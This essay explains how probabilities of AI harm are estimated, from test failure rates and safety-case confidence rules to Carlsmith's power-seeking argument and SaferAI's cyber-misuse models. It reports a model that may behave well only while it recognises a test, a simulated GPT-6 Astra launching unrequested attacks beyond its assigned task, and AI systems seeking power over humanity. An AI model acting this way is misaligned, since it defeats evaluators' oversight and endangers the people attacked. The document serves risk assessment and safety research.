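Attackers also learn, so the success rate of attacks can jump from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 2 once someone publishes a request that works half the time. Testers who draw requests from last month's users would miss this jump, which is why Jones and colleagues list adaptive attackers as a limit of their forecasts.

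Dependence between trials can make a test look much larger than it is. A million trials might consist of 1,000 different requests, each repeated 1,000 times. If some requests nearly always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repetitions add almost no information. A test with no failures then limits the share of dangerous requests to about 3 in 1,000, rather than 3 in a million. Salako and Muhammad cite research showing that even small departures from independence can greatly change conservative estimates.

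The hardest problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts, a possibility that Bengio finds especially worrying. An evaluator might give this a 10% chance, and think that such a model would fail once in 1,000 real uses. If the model behaves the same in tests and in use, she expects one failure in a million. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

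or about 1 in 10,000. Another million clean trials would not lower this much, because both kinds of model would pass them. She would learn more from tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or from evidence about whether it recognizes tests.

Failure rates can also be much higher in tests than in ordinary use, because testers who want to see failures often switch off safeguards or create unusually tempting situations.

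### What a simulation percentage means

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking.

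The 29.2% figure is an estimate of how often that version of Astra would complete such an attack if the institute repeated the simulation under the same conditions. It is neither the probability that Astra will attack someone during a customer's task nor the institute's credence that the model is unsafe.

Percentages alone also don't show how precise the estimates are. Fourteen attacks in 48 runs and 292 in 1,000 would both give 29.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 18% to 43% in the first case and 26% to 32% in the second. More runs of the same simulation would narrow the range but wouldn't show what Astra does in a different one.

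Comparing the two models is safer than relying on either percentage alone, if both faced the same conditions. But the rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often its attempts succeed. Two models could try equally often and still get very different scores because one is better at hacking. A developer would want to know whether the difference comes from attempts or skill, since training a model not to attempt attacks is a different task from limiting its skills.

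Turning 29.2% into a forecast would require several more numbers. One could guess that 1 in 100,000 real tasks resembles the simulation, and that the filters stop 99% of the attacks that Astra would otherwise complete. The chance of an attack would then be

0.292 × 0.00001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00000003

per task, or about three attacks in 100 million tasks. If only 1 in 10 million tasks resembles the simulation, the expected number falls to 0.03. The institute could measure the 29.2% more precisely, but the forecast would still vary a hundredfold with the guess about how often such situations arise.

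## Probabilities attached to safety arguments

A failure rate from a simulation supports a conclusion about deployment only if other claims also hold, for example that real tasks resemble the simulated ones and that the safeguards will work outside the laboratory. A safety case lays out these claims with the evidence for each, so readers can see where the argument might fail. Some researchers would also assign a probability to each part of the argument and calculate how confident to be in the argument as a whole.

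### From evidence to the top claim

In the cyber example from Barrett and colleagues, the top claim is that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests partly on the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer argues that it would react in time. This argument includes the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline.

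In a step known as decomposition, Barrett and colleagues break the seven-day claim into three smaller ones: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five, and the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. The time limits add up to seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. They state this assumption separately, as a "side-claim", so that reviewers notice it.

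Evidence comes at the bottom of the argument. The shutdown claim rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test resembled a real emergency. Elsewhere the developer uses substitution, drawing a conclusion about something it needs to know from something it can measure. In the example, no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and the developer infers that an attack using AI wouldn't either. The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't present the argument as strong.

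Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could draw a safety case as a diagram and, if they wished, assign a probability to each box and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. Developers who do this need a way to turn doubts into probabilities and a rule for combining them.

### Defeaters

Defeaters, the reasons to doubt parts of a safety case, come in three main types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Attackers have sometimes used new methods for weeks before anyone noticed, which counts directly against the claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day.
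- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. An example would be the discovery that staff had filled in the times of the shutdown test from memory.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The shutdown test may have gone perfectly, but executives with revenue at stake might ignore the protocol in a real emergency.

If an undermining or undercutting defeater succeeds completely, the evidence no longer supports the conclusion, and the assessor should return to roughly the credence she had before seeing it. A rebutting defeater can lower her credence below that level.

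Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they want to conclude that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws, and mention that external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read a "risk case" by independent experts alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both sides.

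### Soundness before numbers

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby require the argument to be logically sound before anyone calculates a probability. Each reasoning step should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises and side-claim are. The evidence for each basic claim must also pass a threshold of credibility. If reviewers confirm a defeater, or can't settle whether it holds, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer must then change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

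*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists probabilistic assessment as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, the debate over defeaters and the risks that remain.

Assessors judge whether evidence is weighty enough with the before-and-after measures mentioned earlier, which Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. One, named after Keynes, is

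log[P(C|E) / P(C)]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. If the shutdown test raises an assessor's credence from 50% to 80%, the measure is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If she already gave the claim 80%, it is zero.

The Keynes measure works poorly for claims that are already likely. Evidence that raises a credence from 90% to 99% scores 0.095, and evidence that raises it to 99.9% scores 0.104, although the second leaves a tenth as much doubt. A measure named after the statistician I. J. Good separates them better, with scores of 2.4 and 4.7. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The difference matters because safety cases need very high confidence in their parts.

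A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. The developer might look for new attacks in criminals' online chats and in reports that companies share about their own networks. Suppose the chats leave an assessor 80% sure that monitoring works, and the company reports also look good. If good reports were 90% likely with working monitoring and 30% likely without it, her credence rises to 92%. If the companies merely repeat what they read in the chats, it stays at 80%.

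Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby don't say what value of these measures is high enough. Assessors have to choose a threshold to suit the system and supply the probabilities themselves.

### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose a claim follows from several components, all of which must be true. If the components are independent, the chance that all are true is found by multiplying:

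confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This is the product rule. The other rule starts from the doubt in each component, d = 1 − c. The chance that at least one component is false can't be more than the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts every such case at least once. Therefore

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This "sum of doubts" rule holds however the components are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. The two sides are equal when no two components can be false together.

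Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on the seven-day claim, with invented figures:

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

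The seventh component, the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay, has a probability of 80%. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other rule gives a minimum of −50%, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

Both rules also give 99.3% as the probability each of the seven components needs for 95% overall. The product rule gives 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and with a hundred, each would need about 99.95%.

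Few people could show that they are calibrated at probabilities as high as 99.3%. If an assessor assigns 99.3% to each of seven components but is right only 98% of the time, the probability that all seven hold is 0.98⁷, or 87%. Someone would have to score hundreds of her judgements to notice the mistake.

The 17% also doesn't mean that the seven-day claim is 83% likely to be false. If detection takes two days and the update takes three, one of the components is false but the developer still finishes within a week. Neither rule accounts for this possibility, so both tend to give figures that are too low.

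Multiplying the probabilities of subclaims can also penalize careful work. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of a claim, then splits it into five independent parts and is 98% sure of each. Multiplying these gives about 90%, although she has only examined the claim more closely. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

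### Different rules for different arguments

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give low figures for almost any large argument, whatever its structure. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. The table shows their results for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

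| How the three claims support the larger one | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and any relationship between them is possible | 1 minus the sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Product, with the second and third raised to 89% and 95% given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts matter equally | Average | 85% |
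| The strongest covers everything that the other two do | Highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent argument for the same conclusion | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row, because staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that Barrett and colleagues worded the later claims to assume the earlier stages had succeeded. The product is therefore exact for those three claims, without assuming independence.

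The last row shows how to reach high confidence without near-certainty about every component. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which should never run but which a fault might activate. Testing makes them 95% confident, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects the program without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Similarly, two independent arguments at 92% each would provide the 99.3% that each component of the seven-day claim needs.

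An assumption that both arguments share can undo most of this gain. Suppose an evaluator has two arguments that a model won't help with a major cyberattack. It failed a set of hacking tests, and its safeguards blocked every harmful request in another set. She is 90% confident in each argument, so if they were independent she could be 99% confident in the conclusion. But both would fail if the model had recognized the tests and changed its behaviour, and she gives that a 5% chance. If it hadn't, each argument has about a 5.3% chance of failing for some other reason. Her confidence should be

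0.95 × (1 − 0.053²) ≈ 0.947

or about 95%. The second argument has roughly halved her doubt instead of cutting it to a tenth. Further arguments that rely on the same assumption could never take her above 95%, so she would do better to investigate whether the model recognizes tests.

An assessor's starting opinion can also be a shared assumption. Suppose an engineer was 90% sure that the program had no unreachable code before seeing any evidence. Testing alone would raise this to 95%, while the static analysis is so poor that it alone would leave her at 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% still gives 99.5% confidence, but she should stay at 95% because the analysis adds no information. Comparing credences before and after each piece of evidence, as the Keynes measure does, would reveal the mistake.

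Bloomfield and Rushby account for shared assumptions by adding a side-claim that the arguments are independent enough. If engineers are 90% sure of that, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and a second argument shouldn't make the conclusion less likely. If the arguments overlap completely, the engineers still have the 95% from testing, so their overall confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

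### The case against the calculations

All these calculations give exact answers that can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve earlier techniques for NASA. Most used networks of conditional probabilities or Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps disbelief separate from lack of evidence. The techniques' inventors usually defended them with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve techniques. They had no suitable example to change for the other three.

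In six techniques, good evidence about some claims could hide bad evidence about others. In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, and the calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and support fell to 0.08.

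Another technique used the assessor's confidence that engineers had identified every hazard. It gave a 90% chance that the system was safe when that confidence was 99.9%, and still gave 86% when it was 0.1%. A third technique rated the trustworthiness of a list of hazards using criteria such as whether someone independent had checked it and whether there was information about the staff's competence. A list from two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high rating, because evidence of their incompetence counted as information about competence.

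Evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments, and a technique's answers differed from theirs by about as much as the students' own answers changed when they repeated the task. But the researchers seem to have tuned and tested the technique on the same answers, and the students may have been wrong. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it.

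Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail in unusual cases and still be right most of the time, but they think its supporters have to prove that it is, using experiments or historical records. Different people should get similar answers for the same argument, as should different acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems given higher confidence should also have fewer accidents. Agreement between people is the easiest of these tests to pass and proves the least, since a method that always answered "medium" would pass it.

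Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the earlier techniques used arithmetic to judge whether an argument was sound, while Assurance 2.0 settles that before doing any arithmetic. According to Barrett and colleagues, they also defended their original rules as conservative. They maintain that the 2025 method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples as well.

The reply depends heavily on the logical review. Suppose a system has 20 equally important hazards, and an assessor is 95% confident that engineers have controlled each of 19 but only 5% confident about the last. The averaging rule gives 90.5%, although the chance that all 20 are under control can't be more than 5%. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers should reject the claim about the last hazard before anyone calculates an average, in which case the counterexample fails. But if they miss the problem, or the developer has set a low threshold for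 evidence, the average will hide it. It is also harder now to defend the rules as conservative, because averages and products of doubts can give much higher figures than the original rules did.

None of this meets Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence that the numbers are accurate. That evidence would be hard to collect for AI because accidents are rare, developers usually keep safety arguments confidential, and nobody has a long record of similar systems.

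### Stating the doubts in words

Many practitioners would leave the numbers out. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that a single number could capture what they knew about a piece of evidence. A written doubt can also be more useful than a number like "70% confidence in the side-claim" because it can suggest a remedy. For example, "Executives might ignore the shutdown protocol if the system is earning a lot of money" suggests a remedy such as giving someone independent the power to shut it down.

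Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials disagreed about what it meant to say the plan had a "fair chance". Their opposite example is the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite the engineers' unquantified warnings. Written doubts also have to be added up. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept ten minor warnings from a static analysis but not a hundred, and a reader can't tell which is the case from the word "minor".

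Slides from NCC Group (2024), where Bloomfield works, present calculation as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs. They leave the decision about whether a system is safe to a written statement signed by an evaluator. In the version that Barrett and colleagues suggest for AI, the evaluator states that she understands the system, has looked for doubts and has identified evidence that could prove her wrong.

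After applying the method, Barrett and colleagues agree that the absolute figures are hard to defend. They expect that confidence in a complete cyber safety case could easily fall to zero under the original rules. One of their doubts cannot be quantified, because the developer relies on monitoring to catch unknown types of attack, and estimating how often monitoring will fail requires some knowledge of those attacks. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence this way because the work leads to better safety cases.

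Barrett and colleagues calculated how dismissing either of two defeaters would change overall confidence in the seven-day argument. Removing the doubt about slow detection would raise it from 17% to 25%, while removing the doubt about executives would raise it to only 20%. Under the product rule, the first improvement is larger whatever the other components are, because raising one component from 60% to 85% multiplies the total by 1.42, while raising the other from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 1.13. The developer can therefore learn which doubt matters more without trusting the 17%. The ranking does depend on the guesses for those two components, and the developer should also consider how much work each investigation would take.

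Bloomfield and Rushby give another example, using probabilities they admit they made up. Their model of software testing implied a 33% chance that a faulty program would pass its tests. By varying the model's inputs, they traced part of the problem to the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Requiring a specification that engineers can easily test cut the chance to 13%. Neither figure is evidence about real software, but the exercise drew attention to a part of the argument they had assumed was sound.

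People have begun to apply the method to a real AI developer's work. Rushby lists a Google DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities in language models, which was organized as a safety case. Rushby also lists a later external review in which Arcadia Impact, the group behind Barrett and colleagues' paper, restructured the study using Assurance 2.0. Anyone who reports a numerical confidence for a case like this should also publish the figure for each component, the rule used to combine them and the assumptions they share. A regulator could then replace a figure they dispute and see whether the conclusion changes.

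## Probabilities from models of how harm occurs

A safety case argues that a system is safe, while a risk model starts from a source of danger, such as an AI system's skill at hacking, and traces the events that would have to happen before it caused harm. An analyst who gives each event a probability can then calculate the probability of the harm.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that humanity will lose power to AI systems by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans using an accurate picture of what power over people would allow them to do.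 Carlsmith gives each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
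| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but left the six figures unchanged. Small changes of opinion can double the product. If both of the 40% figures rose to 57%, for example, it would be 10.4%.

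He warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also had two general doubts, both suggesting that his estimate might be too high. The argument describes a very specific future, and such predictions are usually wrong. Most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, and he couldn't fully correct for their influence on him.

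### The many-steps objection

Splitting an outcome into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten events, each 99% likely given the earlier ones. Its probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% would calculate 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

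The usual reply is that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage because he already assumes that people have strong incentives to build these systems and that safe ones are much harder to make. Without those assumptions, his figure would have to be much lower, perhaps 15%. Using 15% in the product by mistake would reduce the total from 5.1% to 1.2%. If the conditional probabilities are correct, the product is exact for any number of steps.

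This answers the mathematical part of the objection but not the psychological part. To judge the fifth premise, a person has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments have failed to prevent it. Carlsmith accepts that people may not adjust enough to such assumptions, but he points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

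As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to the 5.1% from the six-premise version, but the agreement is weak evidence because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. The shorter argument does not require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least 5.1%, though rounding could explain the gap. A better check would randomly assign people to one version or the other and compare their answers, as survey researchers do with different wordings.

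A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as a group of people using AI to take control.

Listing alternative routes has the opposite effect from listing required steps. If hackers have a 40% chance of getting into a company's network by tricking an employee and, independently, a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw, their chance of getting in by at least one route is

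1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3) = 58%

Adding another independent route with a 25% chance of success raises the overall chance to 68.5%. An analyst can therefore make the same attack look unlikely by listing everything the attackers need, or likely by listing every route they could try, so a fair model has to include both.

### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of each step is correct only if the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, although analysts can rarely justify it. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

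Suppose an analyst gives the next AI model a 30% chance of being able to write working malware and a 30% chance of being able to hide malware from security software. If the two abilities were independent, the chance that the model has both would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But if 80% of models that can write malware can also hide it, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. An analyst who assumed independence would have underestimated the chance of both by a factor of more than two and a half, even though both 30% figures were right.

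Assuming independence can also overstate the probability of harm. An attacker's first step may alert the defenders and make the next step harder. If two steps each succeed 30% of the time overall, but the second succeeds only 10% of the time after the first succeeds, the chance that both succeed is 3%. Assuming independence would give 9%.

### What an average leaves out

Analysts are usually unsure about each probability and about how the steps are related. They can express this uncertainty by replacing each single figure with a range of possible values, some more likely than others. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* does this for an argument like Carlsmith's and gets a mean risk of about 1.6%, with a wide distribution around it.

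A mean of 1.6% can describe very different beliefs. One analyst might be confident that the risk is close to 1.6%. Another might think there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly easy to control, which would make the risk 0.2%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control, which would make the risk 14.2%. Her mean is also 1.6%:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 14.2% = 1.6%

She thinks the risk is probably much lower than the mean of 1.6% and possibly much higher, and she is sure it isn't close to 1.6%. If she reports only the mean, readers will probably think she expects the risk to be about that size. Nearly nine tenths of the mean comes from the unlikely case in which AI is hard to control. Reporting only the most likely figure, 0.2%, would be worse because it would leave that case out.

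The distribution also affects how much new information is worth, as in the earlier example of the outside review. The analyst who is unsure how hard AI is to control has more to gain from research on that question.

If the errors in the steps' probabilities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the mean of the product is higher. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and the analyst thinks these equally likely. Each step has a mean of 50%, so the mean of the product is 25% if the errors are independent. If both steps must be at 10% or both at 90%, it is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%. Errors in Carlsmith's argument could easily be linked like this, since someone who underestimates how hard AI systems are to control would probably underestimate the probability of several premises.

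### From test scores to yearly damage

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for modelling more familiar harms, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic and that AI seems likely to affect. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine scenarios.

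For each scenario, they estimate

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues begin with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They estimate that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million. The total cost is therefore about $102 million a year.

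The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as spreading through the victim's network (65%) and collecting its files (90%). The cost per success is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The data behind these figures are poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and published figures for the mean ransom payment by companies of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million.

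An expert reviewed each baseline. To see whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would catch large errors, but only one was tested. He might still have accepted a plausible but wrong figure, particularly since he saw the proposed answers before forming his own.

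Murray and colleagues next estimate how AI changes each number. They rank the tasks in each of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. They then ask experts questions like "If this is the hardest task that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to complete this step of the attack?" Repeating the question for about five tasks gives a curve that links benchmark performance to the probability of completing the step. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can find its score on the curve and read off the probability without consulting the experts again.

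This link is the weakest part of the method. There are no data on how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, and the benchmark tasks sometimes only loosely match the steps they stand for. For example, Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate how well criminals will extort money, because some of its tasks involve encryption. They admit that neither of their two benchmarks is ideal for this.

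### Turning ranges into a distribution

Experts give a best guess for each number, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Murray and colleagues turn each answer into a curve that shows how likely the different values are. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

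(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of criminal groups is at least 5, most likely 10 and at most 60, the mean is 17.5. The mean is well above the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a value at random from each curve, multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that shows, for example, the chance that average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

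In each round, the computer takes all its values from the same expert. This preserves some of the links between errors described earlier. Suppose one expert gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 50% for each. Keeping each expert's answers together gives a 1% chance of both steps happening from the first expert and 25% from the second, which average to 13%. Mixing their answers would give 30% × 30%, or 9%, because some rounds would combine one expert's low estimate for one step with the other's high estimate for the next.

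### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues estimated how many criminal groups would be carrying out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses if they used the best AI available in October 2025. The most likely number was 12, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 57.8. If AI could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks, the most likely number was 17.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 63.9.

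These intervals are much wider than the difference between the two best guesses. That alone doesn't make the increase doubtful, because an expert who gives a high figure for today's AI will probably give a high figure for better AI too. But "12 groups" is too uncertain to quote as a count. The estimates also come from language models playing the role of cybersecurity experts. In this scenario, the models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than those of human experts.

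AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason in the simulated experts' responses was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attributed the decrease to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges and therefore lowered the mean.

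In the earlier example, an estimator who keeps 10 as the most likely number of groups but narrows the range from 5–60 to 8–14 lowers the mean from 17.5 to 10.3. Expected damage then falls by 41%, although AI has done nothing to reduce crime. Anyone comparing two risk estimates should therefore check that the ranges came from the same procedure.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method also estimates expected loss, while many safety conclusions concern the probability of a very large loss. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 125 attacks that cost $0.8 million each, or from a 10% chance of one attack that costs $1 billion. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack and provide little information about rare, enormous ones. A developer who wants to claim that its AI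 is unlikely to cause a $1 billion attack would need to model that tail risk separately.

### How finely to divide an attack

More detailed models aren't always more accurate. An expert who has followed state hacking groups for years may have a good idea of how often they get into a network, whatever method they use. If an analyst asks about each method separately, the estimate omits any method missing from the list. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole. They could have allowed for unlisted methods with what modellers call a "leak" term, but they set this term to zero to keep the model simple.

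Adding detail to a model also creates more relationships to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, while ten quantities form 45. If the analyst has to guess most of these correlations, the larger model may be less reliable than the smaller one.

### Networks and bands

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events or conditions, with arrows showing which ones affect which others and a table of conditional probabilities for each. It offers a way to handle steps that share a cause. In the malware example, the analyst could add a condition for whether the AI model is skilled at hacking in general. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it is. A skilled model has a 90% chance of being able to write malware and a separate 90% chance of being able to hide it, while an unskilled model has a 5% chance of each. The probability of each ability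 is then 30.5%, and the probability of both is

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.05² ≈ 24.5%

The network also shows how new evidence changes the probabilities. If a test shows that the model can write malware, the model is probably skilled, so the chance that it can also hide malware rises from 30.5% to about 80%.

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too, but each follows one kind of attack from beginning to end. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by several of the people who later wrote up the workshop described below, proposes a broader network. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, this network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and it outputs the probability that a threat has crossed a risk threshold. A regulator could decide in advance what probability would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's approach is more useful to a company that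 wants to know which step of an attack to block.

The arrows in the broader network can't form a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow quickly as conditions are added. A yes-or-no event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs 8 probabilities. With ten conditions it needs 1,024, and few experts could give that many well-calibrated estimates.

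*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, applies a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI systems. A landmark American study of nuclear reactors in 1975 used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure to its possible results. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system with thousands of uses. Under the paper's framework, assessors therefore look for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect.

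According to Murray and colleagues, the framework multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they misuse it. It expresses the result as a band spanning orders of magnitude instead of an exact figure, and combines this with a severity band on a ten-level scale.

Bands are a more honest way to report a rough guess, and two experts who would argue over 2% and 4% may agree on "1% to 10%". But a band may be too wide to guide a decision. The developer in an earlier example should release its model only if the risk of a $5 billit attack is below about 2%, and the band "1% to 10%" includes values on both sides of that threshold. Bands are also hard to combine. If a system has twenty independent hazards, each with a probability between 0.1% and 1%, the chance of at least one could be anything from 2% to 18%.

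### Testing a model of something that hasn't happened

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed what AI risk models still lack. One serious gap is validation. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that AI risk models describe, so there are no outcomes to compare them with. The models are also meant to help prevent such outcomes. The same lack of outcomes limits the scoring of forecasts about rare events.

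Researchers can still test parts of a model. Suppose a risk model assumes that access to an AI system raises the share of novices who can break into a test network from 20% to 40%. Researchers could give the system to 100 of 200 novices, chosen at random. If 25 of those 100 broke in, compared with 22 of the 100 without the system, the 95% range for the difference would be about −9 to 15 percentage points. The assumed rise of 20 points would look too high, and the analyst should lower it.

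Jackson and colleagues recommend designing such trials around the assumptions in risk models. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of trial results in advance, which would stop them from adjusting the model to fit the results. But a trial of novices doesn't show how many criminals will use the system or how much damage they will do. Researchers also can't recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic espionage attack, or test an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

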